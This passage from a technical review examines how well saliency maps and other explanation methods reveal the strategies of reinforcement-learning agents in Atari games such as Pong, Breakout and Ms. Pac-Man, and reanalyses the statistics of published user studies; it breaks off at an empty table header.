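Annasamy and Sycara (2019) ran two of those experiments. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet beside a route it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet. In Space Invaders, they inverted the triangular formation of aliens, and the agent kept shooting from the left although this no longer worked. Rupprecht and colleagues ran the third experiment, on a Seaquest agent that seemed not to understand its oxygen meter. In further runs, it mostly died of suffocation. All three experiments supported the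 claims they tested. The survey therefore shows that researchers rarely check such claims, but not how many of the other 43 are wrong.

Some claims based on saliency maps couldn't be checked. One paper stated that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not think of a way to disprove this. They recommend writing each claim in a fixed form that states which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results.

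They then tested three claims of their own, using agents trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C. Toybox, a reimplementation of some Atari games, let them edit the game's state directly. The game draws every altered screen normally, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring produces. They made Jacobian, blurred-patch and object maps in each case.

| Claim | Change to the game | Result |
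|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a partly built tunnel and aims at it | Shift the bricks sideways, or mirror the bricks, ball and paddle | The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, and the mirrored screen didn't give a mirrored map |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset the score now and then, replace it with random numbers, freeze it, or count down from 3,000 | The agent earned less, by varying amounts, while the saliency of the score hardly changed |
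| The Amidar agent spots enemies close to it and so avoids them | Move salient enemies nearer or further away | Saliency hardly changed with distance |

The Breakout result counts against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. If it had one, the tunnel should matter about equally wherever it is. But the agent may have aimed at the tunnel in its usual place. Atrey and colleagues compared the saliency maps, not the agent's shots, so the experiment doesn't rule this out.

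In Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man, the score result partly supports saliency maps. The score display was often as bright as the player's character, which looked like an error, but tampering with the display did make the agent play worse. The map correctly marked the display as important but couldn't show how it affected play. Random numbers and a frozen score had different effects on play but gave nearly the same saliency. For the object maps, the correlations between change in reward and change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these as insignificant, although their own table has p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. With this many data points, even a very weak correlation is statistically significant, so their conclusion still holds.

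The claim about enemies came from watching the maps, where enemies close to the player seemed brighter. In the object maps, over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and saliency were clearly related for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions. The blurred-patch maps got slightly brighter as enemies came closer, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32 between distance and saliency. But when the researchers moved the enemies directly, only one of the five still showed a significant effect, with a correlation of −0.13. An enemy's distance tends to vary with other things in the game, such as the player's position in the maze, which may have produced the original pattern.

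The experiments cover two games and one training algorithm and don't include SARFA maps, but they still show that a plausible explanation based on a saliency map can easily be wrong.

### Recoloured bricks

Beylier and colleagues combine maps with altered games more systematically. Their maps come mainly from layer-wise relevance propagation. They label the objects on 50 screens, add up the saliency inside each object, and express each sum as a share of the total saliency. Repeating this throughout training for ten agents per algorithm gives a curve for each object, called an "attention trajectory".

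In Breakout, the trained DQN agents and a variant called QR-DQN had about 60% of their saliency on the bricks. For agents trained with A2C and PPO it was about 20%. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{altered}}-r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

An agent that drops from 200 points to 10 has $\Delta r=-0.95$. The DQN and QR-DQN agents came close to −1, and the others stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any agent.

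The maps and altered games together give better evidence than either would alone. The maps indicated which agents would fail and which object would cause the failure, and gradient-based and perturbation-based maps showed the same pattern. The A2C and PPO agents coped with the same new colours, so the failure can't just be how any agent responds to an unfamiliar screen.

The method depends on which objects someone labels. For Ms. Pac-Man, Beylier and colleagues labelled the player, ghosts, fruit, remaining lives and score, but not the dots or energy pills. A profile with these labels would omit the objects most relevant to an Eat Dots agent. The saliency also comes from a layer that the actor and critic share in A2C and PPO, so for those agents it mixes what influences the choice of action with what influences the estimated value of the situation.

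### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Atari Pong, the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball, and an agent can learn to watch the paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that ordinary PPO agents do something like this. The agents scored highly and their saliency maps looked sensible, but when the researchers hid the opponent and let it keep playing, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

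Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, though others had suspected it. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compared agents trained against an opponent that always follows the ball with those whose opponent follows it only part of the time. The first group learned a much better policy, often winning with the full 21 points. The paper's explanation was that these agents used the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was, so they would probably generalise poorly.

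Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because the agent has never seen a Pong screen with one paddle. A gentler change keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball travels towards the agent. The opponent's movements can't affect the ball then, so the agent loses nothing it needs. *HackAtari*, a set of modified Atari games, includes this version. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it to argue that agents estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and reports that agents rely on such shortcuts more generally. It also cautions that a lower score on an altered game may only mean that the agent adapts badly.

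Delfosse and colleagues avoided the shortcut by building an agent that first extracts objects and the relations between them, such as the vertical distance between the paddles, and then chooses its action with a decision tree. A person can delete a relation before training, and an agent trained without the opponent's position has to use the ball.

The saliency maps of the ordinary agents marked the ball and both paddles. Judging by the altered games, the agents did use the opponent's paddle, so these maps may have been quite faithful. They looked reassuring because a human player would expect all three objects to matter in Pong, and because the maps don't show whether an agent watches the opponent in order to beat it or uses the opponent to find the ball.

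## Scoring explanations by what people prefer, predict and choose

People would probably have rated the saliency maps of those Pong agents well, but still would not have guessed that the agents lose the ball when the opponent disappears. Asking for opinions and asking for predictions are different tests, so an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other.

*Subjective* scores record what people think of an explanation, for instance how satisfying they find it. *Objective* scores record how well people do at a task with a right answer or a measurable result, such as predicting a move or solving a puzzle. Gyevnar and Towers use the words this way, but usage varies. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "objective assessment" only for scores that need no human feedback, such as those computed from the agent's actions and rewards. A paper that claims an objective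 improvement may therefore not have tested any people.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings alone cannot show whether an explanation works. Ratings may depend on how the question is worded and who answers it, and researchers often borrow rating scales from earlier work without grounding in survey design. They propose measuring *actionability* instead, meaning an explanation's ability to change what people do. They support this with argument and invented examples from a small grid world, not with an experiment comparing the two kinds of score. Their definition is also rather broad, since a misleading explanation changes what people do as well. It would be more useful to measure whether people do better, which requires deciding beforehand what counts as better.

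### Ratings and preferences

The 2024 comparison in Towers measured only opinions. Twenty-six student volunteers each spent about 20 minutes rating five kinds of explanation for agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. For each kind, they saw one screen per game with its explanation and marked how far they agreed with four statements: they understood how the agent works, the explanation had enough detail, it was satisfying, and they could use it to predict the agent's next action.

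A program chose screens with large differences between Q-values, so the researchers couldn't pick flattering examples. Some participants saw the videos first and others saw the saliency maps first. The table gives average ratings from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral. A "skill" here is a type of short action sequence that a clustering algorithm found in recordings of the agent's play.

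| Explanation | What participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Plan Explanation | A video of the agent using the same skill earlier, plus a note written by a person | 4.0 |
| DSE | A video of what the agent did after a similar earlier observation | 3.5 |
| Skill Explanation | The skill video without the note | 3.3 |
| Grad-CAM | A saliency map | 2.5 |
| Blurred-patch map of Greydanus and colleagues | A saliency map | 2.5 |

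On average, participants rated both saliency maps slightly negatively. Towers finds the low ratings for detail and predictability unsurprising, because a video contains more information than a single image.

The written note raised the rating from 3.3 to 4.0, a much bigger increase than the difference between the two plain kinds of video. People who gave the Plan Explanation high marks were therefore partly rating what a human wrote after watching the agent play.

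The ratings also don't show whether the videos were good examples of what the agent was doing. Towers measured how well the action sequences of different clips matched, on a scale from 0 to 1, using skills from four episodes of Breakout. When an algorithm identified the skills, two clips of the same skill averaged 0.60 and two clips of different skills 0.52. When a person labelled the skills by hand, the averages were 0.53 and 0.37, a much clearer separation. Clips of one of the algorithm's four skills matched clips of each of the other three better than they matched one another. If the skills in the survey were like these, a video presented as another example of what the agent was doing may have shown something quite different.

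None of the questions had a right answer. Participants rated whether they could predict the agent's next action, but were not asked to predict it. A prediction task would have been easy to add, although the videos might have had an unfair advantage, because a clip that starts from a very similar screen probably shows the agent making the same move.

Towers also suggests, reasonably, that saliency maps require more knowledge of the game than videos do, but the ratings hardly support this. Participants knew Seaquest much less well than the other two games, and they rated Grad-CAM and the blurred-patch map lower there, by 0.2 and 0.25 points. But they also rated DSE 0.15 points lower, a drop only 0.05 points smaller than the one for Grad-CAM. Only the Skill Explanation clearly broke the pattern, with ratings 0.25 points higher on Seaquest.

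In the other half of the survey, participants compared nine pairs of explanations. For each pair, they chose which explanation better fitted each of the four statements, or called a tie. Towers reports that they preferred the three video explanations to the two saliency maps 83.3% of the time on average.

The thesis does not give the number of judgements behind this figure, but it seems to be very small. The percentages for individual pairs are all 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100, which are sixths. Twenty-six people could not have produced them, because 4 out of 26 is 15% and 5 out of 26 is 19%. Each percentage appears to come from six judgements or a multiple of six, though a larger multiple would probably give some values in between.

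If it was six, these are the results for the statement about understanding:

| Pair | Judgements for each | Ties | Chance of a split at least this uneven from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Explanation against either saliency map | 6 to 0 | 0 | 3% |
| DSE against Grad-CAM | 4 to 1 | 1 | 38% |
| DSE against the blurred-patch map | 4 to 2 | 0 | 69% |
| Grad-CAM against the blurred-patch map | 4 to 1 | 1 | 38% |

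The preference for the Plan Explanation is probably real. The preference for DSE over the saliency maps could easily be chance, although the separate ratings by all 26 people point the same way. The same caution applies to Grad-CAM's lead over the blurred-patch map, which Towers finds notable for a method that comes from image classification. (One sentence in the thesis has participants preferring Grad-CAM to DSE by 63% to 17%. The published grids show that those figures belong to Grad-CAM and the blurred-patch map.)

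The four statements also seem to have measured much the same thing. The results for "detail" and "predictability of next action" are identical for every pair, and the results for "understanding" differ from them in only one number. Participants may have chosen the explanation they liked for all four statements, so their answers aren't enough to show that an explanation makes an agent predictable.

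Ratings are still worth collecting alongside an objective score, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, however accurate it is. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend checking whether people's confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, because someone who is wrong and certain may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. This check requires the same people to answer questions with known answers.

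### Choosing the sounder of two agents

Greydanus and colleagues also used their hint-pixel agents to test whether saliency maps help non-experts. Thirty-one students watched two videos of Breakout, one played by the "overfit" agent, which relied on the hints, and one by the control agent. They answered multiple-choice questions, then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

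One of the questions was "Which agent has a more robust strategy?" The right answer was the control agent. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of students:

| | Overfit agent | Control agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 15 (48.4%) | 11 (35.5%) | 5 (16.1%) |
| Video with saliency map | 8 (25.8%) | 18 (58.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

This is better evidence than a rating, because an explanation that people liked but misunderstood would not have helped them. The change is also in the right direction, and many students wrote that they switched after noticing that the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots".

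The net change of seven students may be due to chance, depending on how many switched in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.016 if seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, but p = 0.14 if twelve switched to it and five switched away. Even with the maps, 18 of the 26 students who named an agent were right, which is not quite significantly better than guessing (p = 0.08).

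All the students saw the videos without maps first, so their second answers also benefited from a second viewing. Asking them the same question again after adding something to the video also hinted fairly strongly that their first answer might be wrong. Showing half the students the maps from the start would have avoided both problems.

The students also said what visual information each agent mainly used. Without the maps, 21 of the 31 thought the overfit agent relied on the ball, while with the maps, 21 correctly chose the hint pixels. Since 18 concluded that the control agent was more robust, at least three students identified the overfit agent's reliance on the hint pixels without drawing the intended conclusion. Some may have understood "robust" differently, as the overfit agent played well in the videos.

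For the control agent, the share of students who chose the ball fell from 41.9% to 32.3% after they saw the maps. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this is because the maps showed the agent following the ball, the paddle and the bricks. But there was no known right answer for this agent, so the maps could equally have confused the students.

The task was also easy for saliency maps. The overfit agent depended on a small, fixed patch of the screen that no human player would use, and a viewer only had to notice that the map highlighted it. The Pong agents that relied on the opponent's paddle would be a harder test.

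### Solving chess puzzles with a map

An explanation can also help people with their own tasks. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players, rated between 1600 and 2000, fifteen puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle came with one of three kinds of saliency map or with none. The researchers recorded how many puzzles the players solved and how long they took.

| | No map | SARFA | Map by Greydanus and colleagues | Map by Iyer and colleagues |
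|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

SARFA helped players solve puzzles, but both older maps hindered them. Puri and colleagues describe the maps by Iyer and colleagues as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but in their table, players with these maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map.

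SARFA's lead over the better of its two rivals was almost 32 percentage points, but its lead over no map was only about 16. About half of its lead over that rival therefore came from the rival's map making players do worse than they did with no map.

Puri and colleagues observed that the squared-change maps often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. The maps by Iyer and colleagues highlight few pieces. If these were often the wrong ones, a player who trusted the map would have spent a long time looking in the wrong part of the board, which would fit the average of 102 seconds. Speed alone would have been a poor score, however, because players with the squared-change maps were about seven seconds faster than players with no map but solved considerably fewer puzzles.

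The paper reports neither a significance test nor the number of answers behind each percentage. Forty players and fifteen puzzles make 600 answers, or 150 per condition if split equally. But only one of the four percentages, 56.67%, is possible with 150 answers, so the split was unequal or the figures are some other kind of average. SARFA's lead over no map would be unlikely to be due to chance with around 150 independent answers per condition, but it easily could be with around 30.

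A more basic problem is that the test can reward a map that teaches people nothing about the agent. The maps explained the moves of Stockfish, which plays much better than the participants, so a map that marked the right pieces was effectively a hint to the solution. The test also assumes that the agent's move is good. A faithful map of a Ms. Pac-Man agent trained to lose a life would probably make a human player worse, so the map would get a low score because it was accurate.

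Gyevnar and Towers classify this kind of test under teamwork between people and agents rather than debugging. That seems right, because it measures whether an explanation is useful to someone who wants to win, not whether it helps a programmer find out what is wrong with an agent.

### Predicting the next action

In *next-action prediction*, people see an observation and an explanation and choose what the agent will do from a list of actions. The right answer is $\pi(s)$, the action the policy gives for observation $s$. The researcher only has to run the agent to find it, so the test takes little effort and works for almost any game. In variations of the test, people predict the next $N$ actions or the action the agent rates lowest.

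Iyer and colleagues tested their object saliency maps with human participants. Participants first watched a clip of Pac-Man and judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. If they thought it did, they explained the character's movements. They also used maps to predict Pac-Man's next action. In one example, 60% of the group with object saliency maps predicted that Pac-Man would keep going down towards the dark elements, which were the pellets. The researchers conclude that people could link the maps to situations in the game.

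The baseline for the 60% is the share of people who would have said "down" from the screen alone. Random guessing among the nine joystick actions would be right 11% of the time. But a character in a corridor can only go forwards or back, and usually goes forwards, so someone who always predicts "the same as before" could do very well without understanding the agent.

The scoring can also be too harsh. If two actions have almost the same Q-value, a person who picks the runner-up has understood the situation but gets no credit. A researcher could instead record how far the predicted action $a'$ falls short of the agent's choice $a^*$:

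$$\text{shortfall}=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a')$$

People would then lose almost no points for a wrong answer when two actions were nearly tied, but many points for predicting that the agent will walk into a ghost it avoids. Researchers would need to rescale the shortfalls before comparing them across agents with different rewards.

Even a perfect prediction score would reveal little about the agent's long-run aims, because each correct prediction covers only one step. Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so a researcher would have to go through hundreds of explanations and might still not see the larger reasoning. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), for example, two of the three Pac-Man agents survived for about 700 steps on average and the third for almost 6,500.

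Asking people to predict more actions at once doesn't help much. If someone predicts each action correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, they will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time and twenty in a row 12% of the time. The test becomes very hard long before the sequence is as long as a strategy. People can also know an agent's aim but be unable to predict its moves, for instance when two routes to the same energy pill are equally short.

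Gyevnar and Towers discuss three other debugging tests that have right answers. Each has its own practical difficulty, and most exclude explanations that contain the answer.

| Test | Example for Ms. Pac-Man | Main difficulty | What the explanation must not reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Which way will the agent go? | Often easy to guess, and covers only one step | The next action |
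| Sub-goal prediction | Is the agent heading for a pill or escaping a ghost? | There is no agreed way to establish the right answer | The current sub-goal |
| Goal prediction | Which reward function did the agent learn from? | Needs several agents trained on different rewards | The reward function |
| Counterfactual prediction | Which change to the screen would make the agent turn round? | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation | A screen with such a change |

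Because of these exclusions, no single test can rank every kind of explanation. Goal prediction, which Towers and colleagues used with 100 people, can be used to evaluate next-action descriptions. Predicting sub-goals would be most useful for many debugging problems, but a researcher would have to label the sub-goals by hand. The score would then partly measure whether participants interpret the game as the researcher does.

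### Working out strategies and ranking rewards

Several Pac-Man studies have asked people about an agent's strategy over many moves. People need to see more than one screen to answer, so somebody has to decide which moments to show. Amir and Amir's method, HIGHLIGHTS, shows a short clip around each of the moments with the largest Q-value gaps. The clips can be repetitive; if the largest gaps all occur when a ghost is about to catch Ms. Pac-Man, every clip will show a narrow escape.

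HIGHLIGHTS-DIV adds a check for variety. When the summary is full, the program compares each new moment with the most similar one already there, and replaces that one only if the new moment has a larger gap. For example, a summary might include a narrow escape with a gap of 9 and a hunt for blue ghosts with a gap of 4. If another narrow escape has a gap of 7, plain HIGHLIGHTS might drop the hunt to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV keeps the hunt and discards the new escape, because its gap is smaller than that of the first escape.

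The selection still favours moments when a mistake would lose the agent a lot of reward. An agent that spends most of its time eating dots in empty corridors may have only small gaps between its action values there, so a summary could make it seem to respond mainly to ghosts. This matters for any later study of what the agent values.

In 2021, Huber's group tested whether saliency maps improve such summaries. Participants saw either important moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or clips sampled from ordinary play, each with or without maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation. The choice of clips had a strong effect, and people who saw the important moments understood the agents significantly better. The maps made no significant difference to most results, though there was some evidence that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on.

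This result is fairly discouraging for saliency maps, because the summaries gave them context that a single image lacks. But participants had to follow a moving game and a moving heat map at the same time. The same maps might have helped more as still images, or with captions naming the highlighted objects, so the study doesn't separate the effect of the information in the maps from the effect of how it was presented.

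In the 2023 study, the same researchers trained three agents with distinct habits and used altered screens to explain them. Participants selected the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy and compared the agents with each other. They identified strategies best when shown the altered screens. *GANterfactual-RL* reports that participants in the different conditions spent similar amounts of time on the main tasks, so extra time is unlikely to explain the better results.

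Pac-Man's position is the main source of information for all three agents, so selecting him in the object question is correct but doesn't distinguish one agent from another. The researchers gave everyone the point for Pac-Man, whether or not they had selected him. This is sensible, but it raises everyone's score and makes the totals harder to compare with guessing.

The comparison task had a more solid basis, because the researchers measured how the agents actually performed:

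| Agent | Average game score | Average survival (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost agent | 2,035.6 | 708.36 |
| Power pill agent | 1,488 | 696.4 |
| Fear-ghosts agent | 944.4 | 6,490.16 |

The fear-ghosts agent survived about nine times as long as the blue-ghost agent but scored less than half as many points. It is therefore the best choice for survival and the worst for points. This makes for a good test, because someone who just picks the agent that looks more competent cannot be right on both. The blue-ghost and power pill agents are a much poorer pair for testing judgments about survival, since their average survival times differ by only 12 steps and no explanation could reasonably reveal which of them lasts longer.

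Another study that builds on the 2021 work is *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), by Septon and colleagues. With reward decomposition, an agent's Q-values at a junction might split up like this:

| Action | Dots | Energy pills | Ghosts | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| Right | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

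The agent goes left mainly because of the pills, which add 3 points to the advantage of "left". Dots make up the largest part of both totals, but they slightly favour going right. A person who looks only at the tallest bar for the chosen action would wrongly name the dots as the reason for the move.

Septon and colleagues ran two user studies, one of them with Pac-Man. Participants in each saw moments chosen by either HIGHLIGHTS or uniform sampling from recorded play, with or without reward decomposition. The Pac-Man summaries contained five moments. Participants ranked the rewards by how much the agent prioritised them, and the researchers could check these rankings against the agent's real priorities. Reward decomposition generally helped participants more than HIGHLIGHTS did. When an agent's preferences differed only slightly, HIGHLIGHTS improved participants' understanding further.

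The researchers showed still images instead of videos to the groups with decomposition charts, because the charts take time to read. These groups therefore lacked context that the others had. They still did well, which makes the benefit of the charts more convincing, but the study didn't test how well people would do with both charts and videos.

The task also suits reward decomposition unusually well. Viewers asked how the agent ranks dots, pills and ghosts can almost read the answer from a chart that splits its expected reward among them, much as viewers asked about the next action can read it from a next-action description. A saliency map would have been at a severe disadvantage, since its viewers have to infer the reward from a bright patch on the screen.

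## Testing whether people can name a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published *goal identification*, a more demanding test than ranking an agent's rewards. Participants see one Ms. Pac-Man screen and one explanation of what an agent does there, then pick the agent's goal from a list of four. The study compares SARFA maps and next-action descriptions (OAD) with DSE and TRD Summarisation, two methods that Towers had helped develop.

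### Four agents and twenty screens

Two of the four agents' goals, Survive and Lose a Life, are about whether the agent stays alive, so the researchers ended every episode when the agent lost its first life.

The researchers also ended the pills-and-ghosts agent's episodes once it had eaten all four pills and the ghosts had changed back, because it could earn nothing more after that. They had an ordinary agent play the first 100 to 400 steps before the Lose a Life agent took over. Ms. Pac-Man always starts the same way, so an agent that tries to die quickly would otherwise see little beyond the opening.

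The agents' goals are sometimes hard to tell apart from their behaviour. The Lose a Life agent should run towards ordinary ghosts but avoid blue ones, because touching a blue ghost doesn't kill the agent. When the ghosts are blue, it may therefore seem to be trying to survive.

The researchers took five screens from each agent's play, using a program that favours screens with a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values and screens unlike those already picked. Compared with choosing by the Q-value gap alone, this lowered the average gap from 0.476 to 0.408 and raised the average distance between screens from 0.162 to 0.296. The selection is fair to OAD and SARFA, since both explain a single action and should be most informative when that action matters. However, the choice of action on a screen may matter for one agent but not for the other three, and 15 of the 20 explanations for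 each agent concern screens from another agent's play.

The 100 participants came from the recruitment website Prolific. All lived in North America or the UK, spoke English as their first language and had finished secondary school. Fifty-one said they understood Ms. Pac-Man well, 46 had played it once or twice, and 3 had never played it. Anyone who got both opening comprehension questions wrong could not take part.

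Each participant used all four methods in random order. For each method, they read a short description, answered a comprehension question, named the agent's goal on four screens and said how confident they were in each answer. Then they rated the method. This produced 400 answers per method, or about five for each of its 80 combinations of screen and agent. The median session took 14 minutes.

### DSE, a video of similar play

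Making a Dataset Similarity Explanation (DSE) takes four steps:

1. Record a large number of the agent's observations and actions in order.
2. Turn each observation $o_i$ into a short list of numbers, $E(o_i)$, called an embedding.
3. Compute the embedding of the screen to be explained, $\hat o$, and find the recorded observation closest to it:
$$i^*=\arg\min_i\lVert E(o_i)-E(\hat o)\rVert_2$$
4. Play the recording from $i^*$ onwards for a fixed number of steps.

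To build the embedding, the researchers ran 40,000 observations through each agent's network and recorded the activity in a hidden layer. They then trained a second network to compress that activity into 16 numbers and reconstruct it from them. Two screens are therefore close together in the embedding if the agent's network processes them similarly, even if a person would notice obvious differences between them.

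A DSE video shows the agent's past behaviour, which may not match what it does next. If the closest recorded screen isn't very similar to the current one, the agent may act quite differently. Even with a good match, random events in the game can change the outcome. But the video shows the agent moving, eating things and meeting ghosts over many steps, which a saliency map or a next-action description such as "left" does not show.

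### TRD Summarisation, a forecast of the next 40 rewards

TRD stands for Temporal Reward Decomposition, which Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, introduced because a Q-value doesn't reveal when the agent expects to receive each reward. TRD gives the network a separate output for each of the next $N$ steps and one more for everything after that:

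$$q(s,a)=\Big(\mathbb{E}[R_t],\;\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\;\dots,\;\gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[R_{t+N-1}],\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^iR_{t+i}\Big]\Big)$$

These outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value, and the agent still picks the action with the highest total.

The paper's example is a drone choosing between two routes, with a discount factor of 0.95. One route has four coins worth 1 point each, and the other ends in a treasure chest worth 4 points. Their Q-values are similar, at 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. The separate outputs are (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins and (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the chest, which clearly show the difference between steady rewards and a single late reward.

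Nobody can recover the separate rewards from a finished Q-value, so the network has to learn them. Training compares each output with a target taken from the next observation $s'$ and its best action $a'$:

$$q_0\leftarrow r,\qquad q_i\leftarrow\gamma\,q_{i-1}(s',a')\ \ (0<i<N),\qquad q_N\leftarrow\gamma\big(q_{N-1}(s',a')+q_N(s',a')\big)$$

The first output should match the reward the agent has just received. Each later output should match the network's prediction for the same moment made one step later, because a reward five steps away will be four steps away after the next move.

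Towers and colleagues (2024) retrained finished Atari agents, first using recorded play and then for 4 million further steps. The new agents played about as well as the originals. In Ms. Pac-Man, one version with 25 separate rewards averaged 2,756 points, against 2,433 for the agent it learned from. A TRD explanation describes the retrained network rather than the original, although their Q-values are close.

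In the goal study, the four reward functions should produce quite different charts:

| Agent | Typical rewards | Expected chart over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | +1 every 2 to 3 steps | 13 to 20 spikes |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | +1 every 20 to 30 steps | One or two spikes |
| Survive | +0.5 at every step | A flat line at 0.5, falling if the agent expects to die |
| Lose a Life | −0.5 at every step | A line starting at −0.5 and rising to 0 as death becomes likely |

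The last column is worked out from the reward functions, and real charts are messier. In a Space Invaders example from the 2024 paper, the agent's forecast has sharp spikes at 6 and 15 steps but spreads the next two rewards over several steps because their predicted timing is less certain. If the same happens to an Eat Dots forecast, the spikes merge into a band between about 0.33 and 0.5, which closely resembles the chart for Survive.

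TRD Summarisation therefore had an unusual advantage, because the right answer to each question is a reward function and the chart shows the rewards expected from that function. A reader who knew how often each goal brings a reward could answer many of the questions without looking at the maze.

### Overall accuracy

Towers and colleagues compare the four accuracy figures with the 25% expected from guessing but report no significance test for that comparison. The intervals and p-values in the table were calculated for this report from their published counts.

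| Method | Correct answers out of 400 | Reported accuracy | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value against 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE | 213 | 53.0% | 48% to 58% | below 0.001 |
| TRD Summarisation | 140 | 34.9% | 30% to 40% | below 0.001 |
| OAD | 115 | 28.7% | 24% to 33% | 0.09 |
| SARFA | 91 | 22.5% | 19% to 27% | 0.33 |

(The reported percentages differ slightly from the counts, since 91 out of 400 is 22.75%. The researchers probably averaged over questions that did not all receive exactly five answers.)

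Neither baseline is clearly different from guessing. OAD may help a little, but SARFA almost certainly doesn't help much, since the top of its interval is only 27%. The ranking in the middle of the table is uncertain, as OAD's lead over SARFA has a p-value of about 0.05 and TRD Summarisation's lead over OAD has a p-value of about 0.06.

These calculations treat the 400 answers as independent, although each person gave four of them. If some people were much better than others at using a method, the intervals would be too narrow. The number of correct answers per person suggests that this has little effect for the baselines. If everyone guessed, about 68 of 100 people would get at least one of their four questions right, and about 5 would get three or four right. The actual numbers were 72 and 8 for OAD, and 67 and 5 for SARFA.

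With DSE, some participants were more accurate than others. Nine got none of their four answers right and eleven got all four right, whereas we would expect about five and eight if the answers were independent and had the same overall accuracy. DSE's interval should therefore be somewhat wider, but its lead is far too large for this to change the conclusion.

The answers are also all about the same 20 screens. A different 20 might have been easier or harder, and the p-values don't account for that. The researchers have released the anonymised answers, so anyone can run an analysis that allows for differences between screens as well as between people.

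### Which goals people chose with OAD and SARFA

The next two tables show what participants chose for each agent, with the correct answers in bold. Each row should contain 100 answers, but some have one or two more or fewer.

With OAD, the choices were:

| Agent's real goal | Chose Eat Dots | Chose Pills and Ghosts | Chose Survive | Chose Lose a Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | **25** | 12 | 41 | 24 |
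| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 32 | **18** | 30 | 18 |
| Survive | 24 | 12 | **46** | 18 |
| Lose a Life | 30 | 17 | 27 | **26** |

For the Eat Dots agent, people chose Survive far more often than the right answer. For the pills-and-ghosts agent, they mostly chose Eat Dots or Survive, and only 18 answers were right. The right answer was the most common one only for the Survive agent. Answers for the Lose a Life agent were spread fairly evenly, except that fewer people chose pills and ghosts, so people rarely recognized the agent's strange goal from reading its next move.

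With SARFA, they were:

| Agent's real goal | Chose Eat Dots | Chose Pills and Ghosts | Chose Survive | Chose Lose a Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat Dots | **27** | 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts | 25 | **21** | 33 | 20 |
| Survive | 23 | 33 | **27** | 16 |
| Lose a Life | 37 | 22 | 25 | **16** |

Here the most popular answer is wrong in every row. The Eat Dots row is close, with 30 answers for pills and ghosts and 27 for the right goal. For the pills-and-ghosts agent, 33 answers were Survive and 21 were right. For the Survive agent, the most popular answer was pills and ghosts. The Lose a Life row is the worst, with only 16 right answers and more than a third of the answers for Eat Dots.

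Towers and colleagues conclude that people using SARFA "consistently misinterpret" the agent's decisions, and suggest that the features people consider important for a goal differ from those important to the network. This may be true, but the table doesn't establish it. If people had guessed at random, the most popular answer would be wrong in all four rows about 32% of the time ($0.75^4$). A chi-squared test of whether people's choices depended on the agent's goal gives a p-value of about 0.2 for SARFA, and nearly the same for OAD. The simpler reading is that people learned almost nothing about the goal from the maps. Consistent misinterpretation would be more interesting, because it would mean that the maps carried information and people misread it.

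### Skill and habit

With OAD, participants chose Survive in 46 of 100 answers about a Survive agent, but also in 98 of the 300 answers about other agents. Some of the 46 correct answers may therefore reflect a tendency to answer "Survive" rather than anything participants learned from the explanation.

A fairer measure is how much more often people chose a goal when it was the agent's actual goal than when it wasn't. Towers and colleagues don't report this, but it can be calculated from their counts. The first percentage in each cell below is how often people chose the goal for the agent that had it, and the second is how often they chose it for the other three agents.

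| Goal | DSE | TRD Summarisation | OAD | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
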